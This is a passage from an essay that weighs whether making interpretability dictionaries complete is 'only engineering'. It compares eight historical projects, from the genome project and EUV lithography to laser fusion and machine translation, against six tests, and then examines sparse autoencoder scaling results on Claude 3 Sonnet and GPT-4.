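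In April 2003, the Human Genome Project announced that it was complete, two years early and at a cost of $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. In 1990, a forecaster could have defended a prediction of on-time delivery more easily for this project than for LIGO, because the work was one operation repeated many millions of times. Laboratories could divide up the chromosomes, and a cheaper machine helped all of them at once. Anyone could measure progress by counting the letters sequenced, and the project allowed at most one error in 10,000. It passed the tests on miniature trials, a definition of success, and reproduction by outsiders.

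However, the project had promised only the part of the genome that contains most of the genes, and "completion" meant reading about 99% of that part. Around 8% of the whole genome stayed unread until 2022. Much of the missing part consists of repeats, such as the stretches near the middle of each chromosome where a unit of 171 letters occurs thousands of times. When the machine reads only several hundred letters at a time, pieces from different places in such a stretch are almost identical, so software can't match each one to its place. More machines of the same kind would have produced more pieces with the same problem.

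The Telomere-to-Telomere consortium closed the gaps with new machines that read tens of thousands of letters at a time, and sometimes more than 100,000. Pieces that long span many repeats or contain enough small differences to be placed correctly. The consortium's 2022 sequence added nearly 200 million letters. It came from a cell line without a Y chromosome, and the Y sequence was completed in 2023. The claim that only engineering remained was therefore true of the first 92% of the genome with the methods of 1990, but not of the last 8%. Claims about near-complete dictionaries could be wrong in the same way, because success with the features that are easy to find is weak evidence about the rest.

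The medical promises took much longer to fulfil. When US President Bill Clinton announced the first draft of the human genome in June 2000, he predicted that it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". Ten years later, Nina Paynter and colleagues tested a score based on 101 genetic variants in about 19,000 women who had been followed for 12 years. Once they accounted for the usual risk factors, the score did not improve predictions of heart disease. Family history, which a doctor can ask about, did help to identify women at risk.

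Some benefits did come, including a treatment for sickle-cell disease that regulators in Britain and the United States approved in late 2023. It edits a genetic switch called BCL11A, which researchers had identified as important in 2007 and 2008 by comparing many people's genomes. But biochemists had known the cause of the disease since the 1950s, so knowing the mutation responsible was far from enough to develop this treatment.

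The genome project produced a sequence of letters, but using it in medicine required knowing what the letters do. Interpretability has a similar step, from thousands of separate findings to an understanding of the whole model, which Bricken and colleagues called another fundamental barrier in 2023. A forecaster who had given one probability to "the genome project will succeed" would have been right about the sequence but decades off on its medical use.

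### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through or off a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Finer patterns need light with a shorter wavelength. By the 1990s the industry was preparing to use light of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Moving to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nanometres, would make the wavelength about 14 times shorter.

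Nearly all materials absorb EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine must work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. An ordinary mirror reflects almost no EUV light. Physicists solved this by stacking dozens of thin layers of molybdenum and silicon so that their faint reflections reinforce one another. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese company NTT presented the first images in 1986 to an audience that found them hard to believe. In 1990 a group at Bell Labs printed lines about 50 nanometres wide.

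In 1997 Intel and other chipmakers formed a company, EUV LLC, and committed about $250 million to research at three American national laboratories. The physics was known, and the partners wanted to build a machine that used it. They had a working prototype by 2001, and Intel expected to use the technology in production in 2005. Several other methods were competing for the same role, and doubters pointed to the machines' high cost and weak light.

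A budget for the light shows why the second doubt was serious. The best layered mirrors reflect about 70%, and the light meets about 11 reflecting surfaces on its way to the wafer, including the mask. The share that arrives is

0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02

or 2%. Small gains in the mirrors multiply, so raising each from 70% to 72% would deliver about a third more light. But the layers were already close to their theoretical limit, and the shortfall was much larger than a third. To expose more than a hundred wafers an hour, the machine needed a light source of about 250 W. Around 2011 the sources in the first machines that customers could try gave roughly 10 W, about 25 times too little.

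Manufacturers had originally asked for only about 115 W because they assumed a more sensitive coating would become available. It didn't, so the required power rose while the engineers were still working towards the original target. If one row of a budget is far short of its target, the schedule can fail even when all the other rows are on target.

The source that finally worked drops about 50,000 tiny beads of molten tin a second through a vacuum. One laser pulse flattens each bead into a disc, and a second, much stronger pulse turns the disc into a plasma that emits EUV light. Flattening the bead lets the second pulse heat more of the tin, which raised the share of laser energy converted into useful light severalfold. Nobody in 1997 could have scheduled this invention, even though it required no new law of physics. In Walter Vincenti's terms, the source was radical design within a project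 that otherwise looked increasingly like normal design.

The Dutch company ASML, which built the machines, reached 250 W in 2017. Samsung began production with EUV in late 2018 and TSMC in 2019, about 14 years after Intel's date. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC had to buy shares in the company and pay for some of its research to keep the work going.

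In the meantime, chipmakers kept improving chips without EUV. They shone the old 193-nanometre light through water, which sharpens the image, and later exposed each layer of the chip several times to get still finer patterns. Burn Lin of TSMC had championed the use of water. These methods gave companies less reason to hurry with EUV. For more than a decade, the sceptics were right about what a factory should buy, although EUV did eventually work.

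In 2001 EUV passed the tests for a small-scale trial, a traced shortfall, a measure of success and outside replication. Its weak point was source power. The industry knew how many watts it needed but had no record of steady progress that it could extrapolate to that figure. A forecaster who asked only whether the physics was sound would have predicted production more than a decade too early.

### Quantum error correction

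A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that such a machine could factor large numbers far faster than any known method on ordinary computers. But qubits are fragile and a long calculation needs billions of operations, so in 1996 the physicists Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond argued that large quantum computers would remain a dream. Ordinary computers can protect a bit by copying it, but under quantum mechanics a qubit in an unknown state can't be copied, and measuring a qubit disturbs it. Many physicists suspected that these facts together limited quantum computing as a whole.

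Shor in 1995, and Andrew Steane soon afterwards, found a way around this problem. They spread one qubit's information over several physical qubits, which together form one logical qubit. The computer then uses other qubits to check whether neighbours agree, without revealing the stored information. The results show where an error has probably occurred. The checks also turn an error of any size into either a complete flip, which the computer can undo, or no error at all.

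The checks can go wrong too, so correction might add more errors than it removes. But by the threshold theorem, correction lets a quantum computer run a calculation of any length with a manageable number of extra qubits, provided that the error rate of each operation is below a certain threshold and errors in different places are not too strongly linked. Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or; Alexei Kitaev; and Emanuel Knill, Raymond Laflamme and Wojciech Zurek proved versions of the theorem between 1996 and 1998.

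A majority vote among three copies of an ordinary bit illustrates the idea. If each copy is wrong with probability p, the vote fails when at least two are wrong, which happens with probability 3p² − 2p³. At p = 1%, the vote fails about 0.03% of the time, but at p = 60% it fails about 65% of the time, which is worse than a single copy. The threshold here is 50% because the vote itself is perfect. In a quantum computer the correction is faulty too, so the threshold is much lower. Early estimates ranged from about one error in a million operations to one in ten thousand. By 2007 theorists had found that the surface code, which arranges qubits in a flat grid, tolerates close to 1%.

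The error rate of a surface code follows approximately

ε(d) ≈ C / Λ^((d+1)/2)

Here C is a constant and d is the distance of the code, the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit undetected. A grid of distance d needs 2d² − 1 physical qubits. Λ is the factor by which the logical error falls when d grows by 2, and is roughly the threshold divided by the physical error rate. A larger grid reduces the logical error if Λ is above 1 and increases it if Λ is below 1.

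The theorem turned a suspected limit into a number that experimenters could aim at, but it did not show that anyone could reach it. In 2002 an expert panel convened by a US government agency set 2012 as the target for a machine of about 50 physical qubits that could perform the full range of operations on several logical qubits. Experimenters missed that date by more than a decade, and nobody had credibly estimated the cost of the larger goal.

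Two sceptics attacked different parts of the argument. Mikhail Dyakonov, a physicist at the University of Montpellier, wrote in 2018 that the state of 1,000 qubits has about 10³⁰⁰ continuous parameters, more than the number of particles in the observable universe, and that nobody could ever control so many. He added that the theorem's assumptions hold only approximately in practice, and that theorists had not worked out how precisely they must hold. His first objection is the weaker one, because error correction doesn't handle the parameters individually. It uses only the results of the checks, and the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of qubits.

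Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has argued since the mid-2000s that errors in a real quantum device are linked in ways that no engineering can remove, and that devices will therefore never get far enough below the threshold. His objection was useful because it led to a prediction that larger codes would stop helping.

In a test on its Willow chip, published in December 2024, Google compared grids of distance 3, 5 and 7 and found that Λ was 2.14. The largest grid used 101 physical qubits, including four for extra clean-up, and made an error in 0.143% of correction cycles. Its logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. In a similar Google experiment, published in February 2023, distance 5 had barely beaten distance 3.

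According to the formula, if the same trend continues, an error rate below one in a million requires distance 27, or 1,457 physical qubits per logical qubit. If engineers halved the physical error rate, Λ would rise to about 4.3, and distance 15, with 449 qubits, would be enough. Supporters of LIGO and EUV had no comparable formula relating performance to the resources required when they first promised dates.

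Kalai urged caution about Google's claims, and one finding was consistent with his concern. In a simpler code that guards against only one type of error, the improvement stopped at about one error in 10 billion cycles, because bursts of errors hit many qubits together roughly once an hour. Google did not yet know what caused the bursts. Still, the plain form of Kalai's prediction had failed, and a group at the University of Science and Technology of China repeated Google's result on its own chip, publishing a Λ of about 1.4 for a distance-7 code in December 2025.

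By late 2026 quantum error correction had passed its central test, but nobody had demonstrated a machine that could break everyday encryption. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number, a standard size for encryption keys, would take 20 million noisy qubits. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to just under a million, running for less than a week. Better algorithms had cut the estimated hardware requirement by 95%, but a million qubits is still more than 9,000 times the 105 on Willow. IBM's 2025 roadmap aims for a machine with 200 logical qubits in 2029.

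Quantum error correction would have failed most of the six tests in 1998. The theorem gave a definition of success, and several groups had proved it independently, but experiments had gone no further than a three-qubit code, and nobody had measured how much more hardware a lower error rate would require. By the end of 2024 it passed nearly all the tests for the goal of storing a logical qubit. The claim that only engineering remained was therefore much better supported in 2024 than in 1998, even though the theorem was the same. Interpretability has neither such a theorem nor a counterpart to Λ. Nobody has proved that if a dictionary meets some measurable standard of quality, enlarging it will bring it arbitrarily close to a full account of a model.

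## Compare it with past claims that failed

LIGO, the genome project, EUV lithography and quantum error correction all reached at least a narrow version of their goal. Studying these successes alone can't show which of their features mattered, because failed projects may have had the same ones. Four failed claims provide a comparison: that doctors could cure cancer by 1976, that lasers would ignite fusion fuel by 2012, that computers would soon translate between languages, and that a map of a worm's nervous system would explain its behaviour.

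### The war on cancer

On 9 December 1969, the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer ran a full-page appeal to President Richard Nixon in the New York Times, under the headline "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer". It quoted Sidney Farber, a past president of the American Cancer Society, as saying, "We are so close to a cure for cancer." Farber added that the country lacked only the will, and the kind of money and planning that had put a man on the Moon five months earlier. The committee proposed to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday, in 1976.

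Farber had reason to hope because he had used drugs to produce remissions in children with acute leukaemia. According to the advertisement, drugs could already cure 4 of about 200 types of cancer and bring temporary remission in 17 others. Together these are about a tenth of all types, and the committee assumed that money would extend this success to the rest.

Congress adopted the date in the summer of 1970, when both houses unanimously called the conquest of cancer "a national crusade to be accomplished by 1976" (Rettig, *Cancer Crusade*, 1977). Nobody in Congress, the National Cancer Institute or the scientific community publicly called this preposterous. In January 1971 Nixon asked for the kind of effort that had "split the atom and took man to the moon". By May he was more cautious and warned of a wait of "unknown and possibly anguishing duration". In December he signed the National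 Cancer Act, which made $1.59 billion available over three years.

Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's Institute of Cancer Research, used the same comparison to dispute Farber's view that only engineering remained. He thought a principle was missing, and said that an all-out effort at that time would be like trying to land on the Moon "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity", in the wording given by the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*.

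Spiegelman was right. In 1976, the year set for victory, biologists were only beginning to learn what kind of fault they were looking for. That year, Dominique Stehelin, Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and Peter Vogt reported that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus came from a normal chicken gene. Imatinib, one of the early drugs aimed at the product of a single faulty gene, reached American patients in 2001 and made one form of leukaemia manageable for most of those who had it.

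The campaign also lacked an agreed measure of success. Bailar and Smith (1986), in *Progress Against Cancer?*, set out how differently the same struggle looked by different measures:

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from cancer | 1962–1982 | +56% |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 1962–1982 | +25% |
| Deaths per 100,000, adjusted for age | 1962–1982 | +9% |
| The same, leaving out lung cancer | Since 1950 | −13% |
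| Five-year survival, relative to the general population | Diagnoses of 1973–1978 | +5% |

They wrote that one could convey anything from "overwhelming success against cancer to disaster" by choosing among such measures. They particularly distrusted survival rates, because screening can raise them without saving anyone. Suppose 100 people have dangerous tumours and 50 die within five years, so survival is 50%. If screening also finds harmless growths in 25 other people, and doctors record these as cancer, then 75 of 125 patients survive, or 60%, but the number of deaths is still 50.

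Bailar and Smith therefore chose deaths from all cancers, adjusted for age. By that measure the country was "losing the war against cancer", and they judged 35 years of effort focused mainly on treatment "a qualified failure". Colleagues wanted to leave out lung cancer because its rising death rate dominated the overall figures. Bailar and Smith refused because they thought lung cancer best illustrated the failure of research on treatment.

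Critics replied in letters to the journal that many patients who died in 1982 had been diagnosed in the early 1970s, before the Act could have improved their treatment. Others calculated that death rates had fallen in every age group under 50. Both points are fair, and the age-adjusted death rate did fall after peaking in 1991. By 2022 it was about a third lower, thanks to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. But in *Cancer Undefeated*, Bailar (1997) still found the effect of new treatments on deaths "largely disappointing", and the National Cancer Institute missed its goal of halving the death rate by 2000.

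Drawing on cases like this one, Casadevall and Fang (2016) argue in *Moonshot Science* that large projects succeed when the basic science is already in place, as it was for the atomic bomb, Apollo and the genome project. This rule fits the war on cancer, but it is much easier to apply in hindsight. Farber believed the science was in place for cancer too, and he knew more about treating leukaemia than nearly all of his critics.

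### Laser fusion

The physics looked far more secure at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a stadium-sized laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The laser is meant to start fusion, the reaction that powers the Sun, in a peppercorn-sized capsule of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen. The capsule hangs inside a small gold cylinder.

A shot begins when 192 laser beams enter the cylinder and heat its inner wall, which gives off X-rays. The X-rays heat the capsule's surface so quickly that it blows off like rocket exhaust and drives the rest of the capsule inwards. If the fuel at the centre becomes hot and dense enough, its nuclei fuse and release helium nuclei, known as alpha particles. These heat the surrounding fuel until it fuses as well.

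GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010), a review by the US Congress's audit office, reports that the building and laser had cost $3.5 billion by 2009. A separate campaign to achieve ignition had a budget of over $2 billion and a deadline at the end of September 2012. Its managers counted a shot as ignition if the fusion energy at least equalled the laser energy.

Underground nuclear tests had already shown that a small amount of fusion fuel can ignite. Nobody yet knew whether a laser of this size could ignite it, and the evidence came mainly from computer simulations. In 2005 a group of independent scientists who advise the US government reviewed the plan. Their report, *NIF Ignition* (Hammer, Bildsten and colleagues, 2005), noted that the target ignited in the best available simulations, but with a small and highly uncertain margin. The group found nothing that ruled ignition out but judged that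 success in the first attempts, then planned for 2010, "while possible, is unlikely". They also expected unforeseen problems, because the experiments would create conditions no laboratory had produced before.

By mid-2012 the laser was performing very well and the targets were smoother than specified. But *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) reported that the best shots had reached only 10% of the campaign's threshold for ignition. The simulation codes had predicted that the same designs would ignite, or at least heat themselves substantially.

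Crandall's reviewers named three main causes. Less of the laser's energy drove the capsule than the codes predicted, and modellers had needed corrections of up to 60% to match the capsule's motion. The implosion was also lopsided, so it compressed the fuel unevenly. And when the capsule imploded faster than about 300 km/s, material from its shell mixed into the fuel and cooled it, but the design speed was 370 km/s. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, each gram of fuel has about a third less kinetic energy at 300 km/s than at the design speed.

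The compressed fuel had reached 85% of the required areal density (density multiplied by thickness), but the pressure at the centre was still only a third to a half of what ignition needed. Fusion depends steeply on several conditions at once, so modest shortfalls in each can combine into a large one.

Steven Koonin, who had led the earlier reviews, said that the best shots produced only 20% of the predicted energy, even after ad hoc adjustments to the simulations, according to Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go*. When the deadline passed, a government official conceded that the schedule had assumed the simulation codes were a good guide. But NIF's express purpose was to validate such codes, according to Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility’s failure to achieve ignition* (2012).

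Experts disagreed about what the failure meant. Several of Crandall's reviewers thought ignition might follow within a few years. According to AIP, a 2016 government review concluded that the question was "if" NIF could ignite in its existing form, not when. Stephen Bodner, who had run a competing laser fusion programme, had predicted since the 1990s that NIF would not ignite.

On 5 December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15. That result came from a series of improvements over ten years, not from a single discovery. The researchers replaced plastic capsules with diamond ones, narrowed the tube that fills them, reshaped the laser pulse and learned to make the implosion rounder. Progress was uneven. A shot in August 2021 released 1.35 megajoules, but the first attempts to repeat it gave at most half as much.

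Simulations were more useful this time than in 2012 because the team had corrected its codes against measurements of similar earlier shots. Before the successful shot, the team estimated the chance of ignition at more than 70%. By April 2025 the best shot had released 8.6 megajoules, about four times the laser's energy.

The claim was therefore right except for its date. Reaching the goal required no new law of physics, but the researchers had to learn how matter behaves under extreme conditions, which they could do only by running the machine. Whether the result counts as a success also depends on how the goal is defined. The laser draws about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so a power station is still a distant prospect.

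### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954 an IBM computer in New York translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English in front of journalists. A typist who knew no Russian entered the sentences, and the machine printed each translation within seconds. The program, which IBM developed with Georgetown University, used six rules and a vocabulary of 250 words. For example, a rule could swap two words or choose between two meanings of a word by checking the word next to it.

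Léon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist who led the work, predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" computers might be translating important kinds of text in several languages. The developers thought that perhaps 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which meant only about 17 times as many rules for a vocabulary 80 times as large.

The estimate was far too low because the developers had chosen the sentences to suit the rules. Ordinary text contains many more ambiguities, and the options multiply with each one. If each of ten words in a sentence has three possible translations, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations before accounting for word order. Each new rule could also interfere with the old ones.

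MIT hired the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel in 1951 as the first full-time researcher in machine translation, and he later became a sharp critic of the field. In 1960 he published what he called a demonstration that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy who finds his toy box.

In the sentence "The box was in the pen", written about a child's toy box, "pen" could mean a writing tool or an enclosure where a small child plays. Neither the grammar nor the surrounding words settle which. A human reader picks the enclosure at once, knowing that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. Bar-Hillel reasoned that a computer would need the same knowledge, and similar knowledge about everything else people write about. He called the idea of giving a machine such a universal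 encyclopaedia "utterly chimerical", and recommended that programs help human translators and leave the hard choices to them.

By the mid-1960s the US government had spent about $20 million on machine translation research. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Labs, judged machine translation slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as human translation, and saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of a useful system. It also found samples of the 1954 output more readable than recent ones. The 1954 program had translated only chosen sentences, while the newer programs worked on ordinary text.

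American funding for machine translation largely dried up for more than a decade. Rule-based programs still found uses where the language was narrow enough. From 1977 a Canadian system translated weather bulletins, which use few words and repeat the same patterns. For broader text, success came from a different method. In the late 1980s an IBM team stopped writing rules and had a computer learn from the debates of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence f, the program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

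P(e) × P(f | e)

P(e) is the probability that someone would write e in English, so it favours fluent sentences. P(f | e) is the probability that f would be the French version of e, so it favours accurate translations. The program estimated both from examples.

Warren Weaver, an American mathematician, suggested a statistical approach to machine translation in 1949, but there were no large electronic collections of translated text, and computers were far too slow. Google offered statistical translation to the public in 2006 and moved to neural networks in 2016. Today's language models easily translate Bar-Hillel's sentence.

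Both sides misjudged the problem. Dostert thought a demonstration on selected sentences proved that only more vocabulary and rules were needed. Bar-Hillel correctly saw that good translation requires knowledge of the world, but he assumed that people would have to write it down piece by piece, whereas a program can learn much of it from enormous amounts of text. His argument showed that one method would fail, but he thought it limited what machine translation could achieve. ALPAC's narrower statement holds up better, because in 1966 useful machine translation of general text was neither close nor predictable.

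Computers do translate now, so a supporter of Dostert could reasonably say that the 1954 claim came true late, if it meant only that machines would one day translate. The claim was wrong if it meant that the 1954 method needed only to be expanded, and only that version would have justified predicting a date.

### The worm's wiring diagram

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long. The biologist Sydney Brenner chose to study it in the 1960s partly because its nervous system was small enough to map completely. His group cut worms into slices about 50 nanometres thick, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and traced every nerve fibre by eye from one picture to the next. In 1986 John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Brenner published the map, which showed 302 neurons, about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one cell releases a substance that acts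 on another, and about 600 junctions that pass electrical current directly.

This is the loosest of the four claims because Brenner's group never promised a working model of the worm by a given year, though many people expected such a complete map to lead to one. The clearest dated forecast came much later, in 2011, from David Dalrymple, who planned to record and simulate the whole nervous system. He expected to finish in two or three years and wrote that he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020. The problem was still open then, although his project had also struggled to get funding.

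A simple equation for the voltage of a neuron i shows what the map leaves out:

C dVᵢ/dt = −g(Vᵢ − V₀) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ s(Vⱼ) + Iᵢ

C is the cell's capacity to hold charge, and the first term on the right pulls the voltage Vᵢ back to its resting value V₀ at a rate set by g. The sum adds the influence of every other neuron j, where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection and s is how much signal a neuron sends at a given voltage. Iᵢ is input from the senses.

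The wiring diagram shows which of the wᵢⱼ are not zero and how many synapses each connection has, but not how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. With about 2,000 directed connections between neurons, the signs alone allow 2²⁰⁰⁰ combinations, although biologists can guess many of the signs from the substances the cells release. The diagram also doesn't give g or s, which differ from cell to cell.

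Other signals bypass the wiring. Neurons release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the body and change how distant cells respond, for instance when the worm is hungry. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton activated neurons one at a time with light and recorded how others across the head responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses often differed from predictions based on the anatomy, partly because some signals travelled outside the synapses.

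The map has still been very useful. In 1985 Martin Chalfie and colleagues used it to choose which neurons to kill with a laser, and worked out the circuit that makes a worm back away from a touch on the head. In 2017 another group predicted from the map that PDB, a neuron with no known role in movement, would help control movement, and confirmed this by destroying the cell.

The best evidence for the optimists comes from the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated its brain of more than 125,000 neurons using the wiring diagram and an estimate of which connections excite and which inhibit. Although they treated all neurons as identical, they correctly predicted most of the effects they could check in feeding and grooming circuits. So for some behaviours, knowing the wiring and the type of each connection can be enough to make mostly correct predictions.

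Three things are still missing for the worm in 2026. Nobody has measured the sign and strength of most connections in a single animal. Nobody has learned in general how neuropeptides alter those connections from one state to another. And no model can reliably predict from a worm's state and surroundings what it will do in situations the modellers did not use for tuning. In 2024 researchers in Beijing connected 136 simulated neurons to a simulated body, which crawled towards food in a realistic zigzag. But many different sets of connection strengths can produce a realistic crawl, so this doesn't show that the simulation's strengths match a real worm's.

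Interpretability researchers do not face these gaps because they can read every weight and activation in a language model. But even a complete simulation of a worm would only put biologists roughly where interpretability researchers started, with a system they can run and take apart but cannot yet explain.

### Eight cases and six tests

The table applies the six tests to each claim as of when its supporters could have made it. "Known steps" means every step used knowledge somebody already had, and "traced shortfall" means researchers could account for the gap between their results and the goal.

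| Claim and date | Small-scale trial | Known steps | Traced shortfall | Cost curve | Success defined | Reproduced | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIGO, 1991 | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | First detection in 2015, after an upgrade |
| Human genome, 1990 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | 92% read by 2003, two years early |
| EUV lithography, 2001 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | In production about 14 years late |
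| Quantum error correction, 1998 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Larger codes clearly helped by 2024 |
| Cure for cancer, 1971 | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly | Not reached |
| Laser fusion, 2009 | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Ignition in 2022, ten years late |
| Machine translation, 1954 | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Reached decades later by another method |
| Worm's behaviour from its wiring, 1986 | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly | Not reached |

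LIGO, the genome project and EUV each clearly passed at least three tests, and each reached its narrow goal by a recognisable version of the original method. None of the other five clearly passed more than one. Two of them have not reached their goal, and the other three needed at least a decade longer than supporters had hoped. This supports using the tests to judge whether "only engineering" was a fair description when the claim was made.

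Partial success on a small scale is weak evidence that only engineering remains. Seven of the eight projects had at least that much success, including all four in the second group. Examples are Farber's leukaemia patients, Dostert's 60 sentences and Chalfie's touch circuit. In each case, the solved part was easier than the rest, and nobody knew by how much.

None of the eight had a measured cost curve that reached the goal, so the table can't show how useful that test is. The genome project finished early without one. Such curves may rarely exist while people are still arguing about whether a problem is only engineering, because once a project has one, its supporters no longer need to make the claim.

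Eight cases are also too few for statistics. If the tests were worthless and someone picked three of the eight at random, the chance that all three would come from the four cases chosen as successes is 4/8 × 3/7 × 2/6, or 1 in 14. That is suggestive at best, and the true evidence is weaker because whoever fills in the table already knows how each case turned out. For example, someone grading the physics of laser fusion as of 2009 would find it hard to ignore what happened in 2012.

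These eight cases can't show how often such claims come true, because four were chosen for succeeding and four for failing. They are also all famous. Historians remember the grand promises and dramatic reversals, while thousands of modest engineering projects finished without anyone disputing their science, and many failed ones closed without leaving a public record. A better sample would include every claim of this kind made in, say, one year's funding proposals, with the predictions recorded before anyone knew the results.

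Even the number of successes depends on what counts as success. Six of the eight, including laser fusion and machine translation, succeeded if it is enough to reach the narrow goal at any time and by any method. Only the genome project succeeded if the goal also had to be reached by the date supporters first hoped for, and then only for the promised 92% of the genome.

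## Measure what dictionaries miss and what capturing it would cost

All eight historical claims failed the cost-curve test, but interpretability researchers do have measured curves for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These curves show how much of a model's activity a dictionary reproduces at each size. The activity that dictionaries miss looks more like an engineering problem than any of the field's other obstacles, because larger dictionaries reliably capture more. Whether money alone can solve it depends on the price and on where the curve levels off.

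### What 34 million features left out

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) published the first test on a commercial model in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the SAEs' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the largest SAE's features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million that did.

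Templeton and colleagues checked coverage by looking for features that matched things Sonnet evidently knew. They gave Sonnet the name of a concept, took the five most active features, had Claude describe each one, and asked a person whether any description picked out that concept. Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. They thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of all the features, even in the one layer they studied.

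They also found a pattern in what was missing. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, they compared how often each word occurs in the training text with whether the dictionary had a feature for it. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature at a frequency of roughly

f ≈ 1/N

where N is the number of working features. A dictionary with 12 million working features therefore finds about half of the concepts that occur once in 12 million tokens. To find a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, researchers should expect to need about a billion working features. This rule rests on concepts that a single word can name, and a billion is about 80 times the size of the largest dictionary they tested.

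A dictionary that has no feature for a concept can still represent it through a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The 60% figure may therefore overstate what the dictionary loses, although someone looking for a single feature for a missing borough would still not find one.

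### Loss as lost training compute

The 79% that Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 measures how well a model predicts text when an SAE's reconstructions replace a layer's activations. On this common scale, 100% is the intact model's performance and 0% is its performance with that layer's activations set to zero.

OpenAI's largest SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million features, scored 98.2% on this scale. But *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the SAE's copies replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

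Both figures are correct. Setting the activations to zero makes a large model's predictions much worse, so even a poor copy of the activations looks good by comparison. Suppose zeroing them raises the loss from 2 to 12, and using the SAE's copies raises it to 2.18. The SAE has then recovered 98.2% of the gap. But a model's loss falls quickly at the start of training and very slowly later on, so the model might have reached 2.18 after only a tenth of its training compute.

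Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, measured how steep this conversion can be. They trained a language model with 67 million parameters and split its weights, rather than its activations, into simple parts. They then compared versions of the split model with the original's training curve:

| Version | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
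| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts kept | 2.72 | 82% |
| Parts judged unnecessary weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Parts judged unnecessary removed | 2.94 | 12% |

A 0.01 increase in loss, less than half a percent, was equivalent to training with 18% less compute. Bushnaq and colleagues note that researchers rarely report this measure, and that comparing it across models assumes the models used their compute with similar efficiency.

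The 95% threshold suggested earlier for near-complete coverage has the same weakness as the older scale. The GPT-4 dictionary would pass it for the one layer it covers, even though using the dictionary is equivalent to losing 90% of the model's training compute. A better target would be for the model to keep, say, 90% of its effective training compute with dictionaries in every layer. A model with a tenth of GPT-4's compute is still capable, so the dictionary does capture a great deal. But it may miss abilities that only the last 90% of the compute produced, and those could matter most for safety.

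### A scaling law with a floor

Gao and colleagues used a type of SAE that keeps the k strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero. They trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4's activations until the error stopped improving, and fitted this formula to the results:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β₁ ln k + β₂ ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

L is the reconstruction error, on a scale where 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation, and n is the number of features. The fitted values are α = −0.50, β₁ = 0.26, β₂ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't contain n at all, so it is a floor that no increase in size can lower. With 128 active features, the formula becomes

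L ≈ 2.14 n^−0.221 + 0.177

and gives these errors:

| Features | Part that shrinks with size | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.101 | 0.177 | 0.278 |
| 16 million | 0.055 | 0.177 | 0.232 |
| 1.6 billion | 0.020 | 0.177 | 0.197 |
| 160 billion | 0.007 | 0.177 | 0.184 |

The last two rows extrapolate far beyond anything the researchers trained. If the formula holds, going from 16 million to 1.6 billion features removes only about 15% of the error, and another hundredfold increase removes much less.

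Allowing more active features lowers the floor, but very slowly. Halving it would take about 3,500 times as many active features, far outside the range where the formula applies. A description with hundreds of thousands of active features per token would also be no easier to read than the activation itself.

A second fit relates the error to the compute spent on training the SAE:

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 C^−0.084

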